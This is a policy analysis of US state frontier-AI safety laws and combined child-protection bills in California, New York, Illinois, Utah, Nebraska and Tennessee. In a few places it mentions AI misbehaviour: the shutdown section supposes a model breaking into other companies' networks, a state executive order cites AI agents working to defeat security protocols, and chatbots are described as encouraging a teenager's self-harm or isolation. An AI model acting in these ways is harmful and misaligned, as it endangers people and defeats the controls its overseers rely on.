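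The advisory office under ALEC's model act would be unlikely to fill this gap, because Morabito describes its job as finding gaps in the law that cause "concrete, non-speculative harms". R Street would leave catastrophic risks to federal policymakers, who have more information and the right security clearances. That is a serious objection to having a state judge whether a model could help build a weapon, but a less persuasive one to a duty to publish a safety framework, which a state can enforce without classified information.

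## How frontier-safety law spread from California to New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that legislators wrote from the start to address frontier risk. No group had spent decades promoting these rules in another form, as bail insurers and doctors' associations had with theirs. The frontier bills still lost provisions before enactment, so when a bill that also serves an older agenda loses a frontier-safety provision, the older agenda is not necessarily the cause.

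Senator Scott Wiener, a California Democrat, wrote the first of these bills, SB 1047. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state then rewrote to match California's law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026.

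### What the four bills require

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the most duties | All developers of covered models | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
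| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; safety plan; shutdown capability; yearly audit | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments | Same as SB 53, plus a yearly audit |
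| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2025 for most duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |

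Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the California and New York laws. This fits the earlier finding that states mostly copy each other's definitions. The laws' duties, deadlines and fines vary more.

The three enacted laws put most of their duties on large developers. Suppose a startup with $40 million in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the startup to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The startup does not need a safety framework or an audit, and the main fines apply only to large developers. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on the same startup if the training run had cost more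 than $100 million. A well-funded laboratory with few sales can therefore train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole the weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

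The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computation could have paid $10 million for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Illinois copied California's compute threshold but not its yearly review of definitions. However, Illinois's emergency management agency must report every year from 2029 and can recommend changes to the act.

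### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and not to release a model that posed such a risk. SB 53 has no such standard and relies on the developer's own safety framework.

The veto explains much of this change. In his veto message, quoted by the R Street Institute, Newsom wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and criticised SB 1047 for applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

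SB 53 still selects models by the computation used to train them, whatever customers use them for, even though this was the part of SB 1047 that best fit the governor's criticism. Wiener instead gave up the power to hold a developer to a standard it had not written itself. The governor's objection to the bill's scope is therefore only part of the explanation, and companies had more reason to care about the standard than about the scope.

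After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the California report proposed that companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have most of the expertise, and that public bodies check what the companies say.

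When the state Senate first passed SB 53, 37 to 0, the bill covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Bennett (2025), in *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, still listed those as its subjects in July 2025. Wiener then added the duties on frontier developers. Whistleblower protection and CalCompute had both been in SB 1047, so Wiener was reviving a smaller version of that vetoed bill rather than attaching a frontier-safety provision to a more popular, unrelated one. The Senate still had to approve the amended bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the expanded bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations.

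Analysts disagree about whether requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks is enough. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework.

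ARI is right about the legal minimum. A large company would probably avoid publishing anything so embarrassing, because customers, journalists and legislators would read it. But this pressure works only on what outsiders can see, and they would have trouble noticing if a developer published an impressive framework and followed it badly. Bailey's argument against detailed rules is not a reason to oppose having someone check whether developers follow their frameworks.

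### New York's rewrite

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have required disclosure and barred the release of models that posed certain risks. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will soon amend it, as Hochul did with the RAISE Act. The amendments dropped the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, and the amended act has no whistleblower protections. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's 15 days, and lowered its casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

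Industry lobbying and a wish to match California seem to explain most of the rewrite of New York's RAISE Act. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". Neither it nor CSIS mentions a trade with supporters of another AI bill. The rewrite weakened the act, but it does not count as dilution without evidence of such a trade.

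### The shutdown requirement

Two requirements in SB 1047 had very different histories after the veto.

| Version | Shutdown capability | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed in September 2024 | Required | Required every year |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Absent | Required |
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | Absent | Optional; developer discloses outsiders' role |
| RAISE Act, early version | Absent | Required |
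| RAISE Act, as amended | Absent | Optional; developer discloses outsiders' role |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Absent | Required every year from 2028 |

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before it began training a model, to have a way to promptly shut down the training, the finished model and any modified copies under its control. People called this a "kill switch", but the developer would have operated it, not the government. Companies running large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

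The main argument for the shutdown requirement is that a safety framework is of little use in an emergency if nobody can stop the model. If a developer discovers that its model is breaking into other companies' networks, and the model runs on thousands of machines in several countries, the developer may be able to stop it quickly only if engineers have prepared for it. The requirement would do much less for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. A sudden shutdown could also harm hospitals or power companies that depend on the model, and SB 1047 would have required developers to take such disruption into account.

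CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047 and found nothing like it in the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Wiener seems to have left it out of SB 53 rather than giving it up late in the negotiations. None of the objections that R Street quotes from the veto message concern the requirement. Wiener most likely omitted it because companies disliked it and he needed a bill that Newsom would sign. CSIS mentions no competing AI agenda in its account.

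Newsom then revived the idea himself by ordering state agencies to draft safety rules that included a kill switch, as Kuang reported in September 2026 (*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. Five days after issuing the order, Newsom named the people who would advise on it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

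This reversal fits Kingdon's theory well because alarming events drew officials' attention to a problem when a proposal from two years earlier was available. The reversal has not yet led to a duty on developers. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the agencies' recommendations were due on November 16, and any new bill would ordinarily take effect the following January at the earliest. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably have to decide whether to support one.

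### How the audit survived in Illinois

In July 2025, shortly after the working group recommended outside evaluation of models, Wiener added a compulsory audit to SB 53. The final text omitted it. CSIS takes the removal as a sign that there was no clear agreement on audits, but does not say who asked for it. The working group is unlikely to have asked for it, given its recommendation. Companies and the governor's office had more obvious reasons to want a lighter bill, but without a negotiator's account, it is only a guess that either of them requested the change.

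The evidence about New York is better. CSIS reports that the first version of the RAISE Act included the audit requirement, which met "fierce opposition". The NYU Stern centre says the requirement disappeared during negotiations with industry, but it differs from CSIS on timing, saying the legislature had first passed the requirement. ARI's November 2025 critique gives some reason to doubt that the legislature did so. In it, ARI praises the act for requiring reasonable safety protocols but names Illinois and Michigan as its examples of states with audit bills.

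Illinois legislators had been interested in audits for some time. *AI Audits*, a memo, compares several audit proposals, including an earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, told Moore (2026) that she wanted "outside reporting rather than reporting from within" (*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*). Staff of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, also suggested changes to the bill's wording.

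SB 315 moved quickly through the Illinois legislature. In April 2026, senators held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills, and in May they introduced a package of eight, with SB 315 as the main one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced the entire text of an existing bill, which was faster than starting a new one. By the end of May, the Senate had passed the bill almost unanimously and the House had passed it with no votes against.

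The biggest difference from New York was that two leading developers supported the Illinois bill. A lobbyist for Anthropic told a Senate committee that the company was in favour, and OpenAI issued a statement of support. The NYU Stern centre says the bill still faced a "fierce tech lobby", but one without those two companies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group behind California's frontier laws, told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, 2026) that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement of a bill with compulsory audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also mentions a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate.

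Child protection, a competing goal, did play a part in Illinois. Edly-Allen had previously sponsored a bill that combined frontier rules with child-protection rules for chatbots. She told Moore that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. SB 315 includes an audit requirement, as did the House counterpart of her earlier bill, but not the child-protection rules. It is unclear whether negotiators gave up those rules in exchange for the audit requirement.

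### What an Illinois audit can establish

Starting in January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result of the audit. The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the documents on the company's premises.

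The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

This audit checks whether a developer complied with its own framework, not whether its model is safe. Suppose the framework promises that biologists will test each new model before release to see whether it helps people make pathogens. An auditor can check whether the biologists did the tests, whether anyone ignored the results, and whether the published account was accurate. But the company could still pass if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous model. The audit therefore addresses ARI's worry about checking what companies do, but not its worry about how little they may promise.

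The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the arrangement to financial auditing, where a firm's reputation depends on its honesty. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. Failure can therefore ruin an auditor, but that risk does not always make auditors careful enough.

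Few organisations have done this kind of auditing before, so Illinois has a practical reason to delay its audit duties until 2028. Other states are trying to build up the profession. In 2026 California created a voluntary credential for auditing organisations (SB 813) and a compulsory register of AI auditors (AB 1405). As Moses points out, neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The register starts in 2029, a year after the first audit duties begin in Illinois. Virginia directed a commission to study licensing.

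### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI encourages several large states to pass matching frontier-safety laws. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls this approach *reverse federalism* and told Politico that the aim was for big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard".

A few states can set a standard for the whole country because their laws reach companies based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in the state. A developer that wants customers in Illinois has to write a safety framework, and would have little reason to write a different one for other states. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet the requirements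 of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could then adopt the states' version.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that states should require published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He wants states to leave national security and highly technical reviews to the federal government. He accepts that bills often include "additional provisions to secure the votes needed for passage" but warns that these can lead to "policy creep".

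That warning is about what happened in the earlier cases, where legislators attached another group's goal to an AI bill. A company that wants states to pass matching laws has a reason to oppose such additions, because each one makes a state's law differ from the others. OpenAI's strategy could therefore protect frontier-safety provisions from dilution, but it could also prevent a provision from passing in a state where it needs the votes that an addition would bring.

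OpenAI has not always wanted laws this strong. In early 2026 it supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill would have shielded developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for catastrophic harm, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Gizmodo, and backed SB 3261, one of the bills with child-protection rules. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Gizmodo also reports that OpenAI supported California's SB 53 only once it looked fairly certain to pass.

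This suggests that OpenAI supported SB 315 partly because its preferred bill was failing. But the audit requirement is a reason to take that support seriously. If OpenAI had only wanted Illinois to match California, it could have asked the state to copy SB 53, since neither California nor New York required an audit. OpenAI may have decided that a yearly check of its own framework would be a small burden, or that customers and regulators would trust it more with an audit. It is unclear whether OpenAI was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, because the company has said that it engaged with Illinois policymakers on the bill but not which clauses it asked for.

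Supporters of lighter regulation object to states setting a national standard at all. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) rely on the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over trade between states. It stops a state from burdening that trade excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. They argue that California's and New York's frontier bills risk imposing such a burden, and that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to fill the gap.

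Lehane openly describes his strategy as using state laws to set national policy, which could help challengers of those laws. But the laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and their similarity makes compliance less burdensome. Once a company has written a framework for California, using it in Illinois costs much less than writing a second one. Incident deadlines still differ, but a company can satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest.

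Another worry is that matching laws could stop states from improving on the first one. Illinois is evidence against this so far, since it added an audit requirement and OpenAI praised the result. California, New York and Illinois all let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only Illinois tried to preserve its audit requirement by insisting that the federal standard include audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could still override the whole act despite this clause.

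These laws spread partly because states copied one another and partly through a campaign. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says that the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set". OpenAI's lobbying supports that view for Illinois but does not explain how the series began. Wiener wrote SB 1047 over OpenAI's opposition, and New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act before California had enacted anything. Legislators wrote the original policy, and OpenAI helped spread a milder version.

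### The stalled bills in Michigan and Massachusetts

Frontier-safety bills can attract Republican sponsors. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's HB 4668 in 2025, and it would require an audit. Massachusetts's S. 2630 takes the milder approach of only having developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS found in mid-2026 that both bills were still at an early stage. Each state's two-year session is about to end, and supporters will have to refile any bill that hasn't passed by then.

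The audit requirement does not explain why Michigan's bill stalled, because the Massachusetts bill had no such requirement and also stalled. Federal opposition is another possible cause. The Trump administration warned states to wait for a national framework, and Illinois passed its law "in defiance" of that warning, according to Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard*. Defying the warning may be harder for a Republican legislator in Michigan than for a Democrat in Illinois, but this would not explain Massachusetts, where Democrats control the legislature. Illinois's SB 315 was helped by being central to a Senate package and by public support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither stalled bill had both advantages. Other AI bills might also have taken up legislators' time, but the lack of progress alone does not show that.

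## Bills that join child protection to catastrophic-risk rules

In 2026, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined frontier-safety rules and child protection in the same bills, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. The bills would have made large AI companies publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and dangers to children who use chatbots. Republicans hold most of the seats in the Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah legislatures, and none of those three states had a frontier law, so adding a goal as popular as child protection might have considerably improved the frontier rules' chances of passing there.

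### From social media to chatbots

Campaigns to protect children online are older than social media. In 1998 Congress restricted the data that websites may collect from children under 13. When parents began to blame social media for harming teenagers, campaigners asked for age checks, parental consent and limits on features that keep children scrolling. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress, is part of the same movement. Utah passed some of the first state laws on minors' use of social media in 2023. TechBuzz News (2026) describes HB 286, Utah's AI bill combining child protection with catastrophic-risk rules, as building on the state's work in that area.

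Technology companies have often persuaded courts to block such laws on free-speech grounds. In an analysis of SB 243, its 2025 companion-chatbot bill, the California Legislature noted that a court had blocked the state's earlier restrictions on "addictive feeds".

Chatbots became part of this campaign through lawsuits. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. By April 2026 at least seven families had sued AI companies over a child's suicide, according to testimony reported in Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (2026). Many other parents had reason to worry. *Research Plan* (2026), by the Tennessee state commission TACIR, cites findings that about two-thirds of teenagers use AI and that one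 in eight teenagers asks chatbots for emotional support or mental-health advice.

This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window. The deaths drew attention to a new danger, and groups that had worked for years on social media policy already had proposals and allies.

### The chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah passed chatbot laws in 2025. Early in the 2026 sessions, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states.

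California's SB 243 combines rules on self-harm and sexual content with reminders for minors to take breaks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it could amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Opponents of Idaho's bias test made much the same objection in 2019. California legislators tried again in 2026 with AB 2023. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes that bill as an attempt at comprehensive regulation.

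States' bills are similar partly because legislators were reacting to the same deaths, but they also seem to have shared text. Nebraska's 2026 law, an amendment from the South Dakota Legislature and a Georgia bill all regulate the "operator" of a "conversational AI service". Nebraska's law and the South Dakota amendment also bar chatbots from presenting themselves as professional mental-health care. People drafting independently would be unlikely to choose so many of the same terms, although this does not show who wrote them first.

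These laws partly meet the tests for relabelling. Their goal and much of the coalition behind them are old, and break reminders would work just as well on a video app. But a reminder that the other party isn't human would be pointless without AI.

### What Utah's HB 286 required

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored Utah's HB 286. The committee's version, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk, and adds a parallel set of duties to protect children.

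| | Catastrophic risk | Child safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue | The same companies, if they run a chatbot that minors are likely to use and that has at least a million monthly users |
| Harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Death, injury or severe emotional distress of a minor, from behaviour that would count as intentional or reckless in a human |
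| Published plan | Ten subjects | Seven subjects |
| Before release | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days |
| Regular reports to the state | Every three months, on risks from the company's own use of its models | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | Same |

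Both plans must explain how the company:

- uses recognised standards
- assesses risks
- reduces them
- involves outside assessors
- updates the plan
- responds to incidents
- makes sure its staff carry the plan out

The catastrophic-risk plan also covers review before release, the security of model weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The company must follow both plans and justify any material change, as in California.

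Under the child-safety standard, companies must judge a chatbot's behavior as if a person had done it. Suppose a chatbot spends weeks encouraging a depressed 15-year-old to avoid her family, and she suffers severe distress. The company would have to decide whether a human who did the same would have been reckless. If so, it would have to report the incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

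HB 286 also forbids misleading statements about either kind of risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

The Utah bill's whistleblower protection would have been broader than Connecticut's, which covers only employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks. It would have protected any employee of a frontier developer who reported a substantial danger to the public or to a minor. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay, but a court could have ordered an employee who sued without a reasonable basis to pay the company's legal costs.

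The frontier half of HB 286 was stronger in one respect than the law Illinois later passed, because it would have required companies to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone. But HB 286 did not require an outside audit of compliance.

The child-protection provisions had two gaps. The 24-hour deadline applied only to catastrophic-risk incidents, so a company would have had 15 days to report a chatbot that had put one child in immediate danger. A companion-chatbot company with $60 million in revenue would have had no child-protection duties, even if millions of teenagers used its product. The Illinois and Tennessee bills instead set the revenue threshold for chatbot companies at $25 million.

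### The White House memo

A committee voted 8 to 0 for the bill on January 27, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of the Utah Senate, a one-sentence memo. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without giving a reason. White House officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. One source told Axios that the officials had not offered any changes that would make the bill acceptable.

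Fiefia kept arguing for the bill on the House floor. He said a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, and that the developer had released the chatbot early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety procedures. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and it never got a final vote, as UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports.

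The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". That is a poor description of the bill, which excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk and allows redactions for national security. But his comment suggests that his concern was the frontier half. Schultz promised that the House would "for sure" go ahead with Fiefia's separate companion-chatbot bill, according to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*.

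Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in support of HB 286. Their group, ParentsRISE!, called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had not engaged with its merits. Combining child protection with the frontier rules thus brought those rules committed allies, but their support was not enough to overcome the White House's opposition.

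The memo best explains the bill's failure. A shortage of time is much less convincing, because the bill had already reached the floor when House leaders set it aside. The companion-chatbot bill passed the House but seems to have failed too. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill-tracker page, lists Fiefia's HB 438, apparently the same bill, as failed. So dropping the frontier rules was probably not enough to get child protection enacted in Utah.

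### Which half survived elsewhere

| State | Combined bill | Frontier rules | Child-protection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | HB 286 got no final vote | Not enacted | Separate chatbot bill passed the House but seems to have failed |
| Illinois | SB 3261 stayed in committee | Enacted in SB 315 | Left out of SB 315 |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 died at the end of the session | Not enacted | Different chatbot rules enacted in LB 525 |
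| Tennessee | HB 1898 passed the House without its frontier half, then died in the Senate | Removed | Safety plans not enacted; a separate law stops chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals |

Illinois comes closest to a controlled comparison of combined and separate bills. On February 3, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed three bills: SB 3261, which combined child protection with catastrophic-risk rules; SB 3262, on companion chatbots; and SB 3312, on frontier developers. She presented all three at the same hearing in April. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) showed the combined bill still in committee in mid-May, with no votes recorded. By then Edly-Allen had turned to SB 315, the frontier law, which the Senate passed 52 to 5 on May 21.

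SB 315 appears to draw on two of her earlier bills. Like the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), it directs incident reports to the state's emergency management agency. Its compulsory audit is also in the combined bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), but apparently not in SB 3312. SB 3261 may therefore have helped keep the idea of an audit under consideration, even though its child-protection plan was dropped.

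The frontier rules did not need child protection to pass in Illinois, and including it might have made passage harder. Industry groups wanted Illinois to follow California and New York. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who represents AI startups, complained that the audit alone departed from the plan for "three states all following the same framework". Adding chatbot duties would have been a larger departure. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and Democrats run Illinois, so the bill's success is weak evidence that a frontier bill could pass alone in Utah or Tennessee.

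Senator Bill Cunningham listed child safety among the aims of the wider Illinois AI package that included SB 315, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

The child-protection goal did better in Nebraska. Senators Storer and Bosn introduced the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) on January 15 as a consumer-protection bill. Its chatbot duties covered services with at least ten million monthly US users. Storer made it a priority bill, and the banking, commerce and insurance committee sent it to the floor with an amendment on March 24. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) lists no further action until April 17, when the legislature postponed the bill indefinitely.

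The same committee had also received the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), a chatbot bill by Senator Bostar. Legislators attached it to LB 525, a farm-data privacy bill that passed 49 to 0, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). According to Ungovr's summary (2026), from July 2027 the law will require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to provide extra safeguards for minors. The law does not require companies to publish a child-protection plan, as the combined bill does.

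Of the four states, Nebraska provides the strongest evidence of crowding out. LB 1083 got through committee and then ran out of time, while a chatbot bill from the same committee became law. The chatbot law may also have removed a reason to vote for LB 1083, since legislators who wanted to protect children from chatbots could now say they had done so. But no legislator is on record as giving either explanation for LB 1083's failure, and after the memo to Utah, Nebraska's leaders might have avoided a frontier bill even without the chatbot bill.

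In Tennessee, Representative Jason Zachary and Senator Ken Yager, both Republicans, introduced a bill with the same title as SB 3261, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. It passed one House subcommittee and two House committees with no votes against. In early April, Yager offered the Senate's commerce committee an amendment that kept only the child-safety half. He told members that the White House had suggested narrowing the bill, according to *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of the hearing. The committee approved the narrower bill 6 to 3.

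LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records that the House made the same change on April 16 and passed the amended bill 94 to 0. By then the Senate had sent its version back to committee, where it died. According to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation*, the remaining provisions required a published child-safety plan, summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports within 15 days, with fines of up to $50,000 per violation.

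Removing the frontier-safety provisions did not save the rest of the bill, so they were not the only obstacle. Legislators also turned two other chatbot bills into studies, which suggests they were generally reluctant to regulate chatbots that year.

Tennessee's frontier rules were dropped entirely rather than diluted. The sponsors seem to have given them up to satisfy the White House. Pairing the rules with child protection made this easier because the sponsors still had a bill left to pass. There is no evidence that other bills crowded the rules out.

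### Why sponsors joined the two goals

The obvious explanation for combining the two is that child protection is popular. Fiefia's announcement, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, said that 90% of Utah voters supported HB 286. That figure is for the combined bill, so it does not show how many voters would have supported the frontier half alone. UCB Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* introduced Tennessee's bill through the lawsuits over children's deaths. Sponsors clearly expected such cases to be more persuasive than a possible epidemic. It is unclear whether the cases won any votes for the frontier rules, because none of the four legislatures held a final vote in either chamber on a combined bill.

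The same advocates worked on both subjects. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, supported the Illinois and Tennessee bills. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Illinois senators about the suicide lawsuits and then about AI companies' own warnings that their models might help novices build biological weapons. Fiefia's announcement credits both AI experts and child-safety groups with helping shape HB 286.

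Sponsors introduced all four bills by early February with very similar terms, and two of the bills had the same nine-word title. A shared template explains these similarities better than each sponsor separately seeking the most appealing way to present frontier safety in their own state, which would probably have produced more variation. Even so, whoever wrote the template may well have chosen child protection for its popularity.

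The duties also overlap. Seven of the ten subjects in Utah's catastrophic-risk plan have a counterpart in the child-protection plan. A company that ignores its own tests to beat a competitor could endanger one teenager or thousands of people. If Fiefia's account of Adam's death is right, a legal duty to follow published safety procedures could have helped.

Campaigners for children's online safety had usually asked for parental consent, age checks or limits on product design. The combined bills instead applied the frontier-safety approach to children, requiring companies to write and publish a child-protection plan and to report incidents.

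The overlap between child protection and catastrophic-risk rules is limited. CCIA's *HB 1898* (2026), a letter from the technology trade association, objected that companies usually build parental controls and similar protections into a finished product rather than the underlying model. The letter overstates how far Tennessee's bill dictated design, since the bill mainly required companies to plan, assess and disclose. Still, the distinction between product and model matters, because a company can make a chatbot safer for children by changing an app's settings, but that does nothing to stop a thief from using stolen model weights.

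### The federal exemption for child safety

Federal policy gave sponsors another reason to include child protection. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, as did the White House framework of March 2026. Sponsors introduced Nebraska's bill five weeks after the order and the others soon afterwards, so the exception could have influenced them. However, a shared template may predate the order, and no sponsor has cited the exception as the reason for the pairing.

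Critics argued that adding child protection to a bill could not bring the rest of it within the child-safety exception. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Tennessee senators in March that the catastrophic-risk plans, disclosures and fines "fall well outside any child safety exception". It quoted the White House framework's position that states should not regulate AI development. It argued that the child-safety half was not exempt either, because that half applied only to chatbots and the framework protects general laws, such as those against child sexual exploitation.

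NetChoice added that a published child-safety plan would help parents' lawyers, who could quote a company's promises in court. Many of the bill's supporters would probably see that as an advantage.

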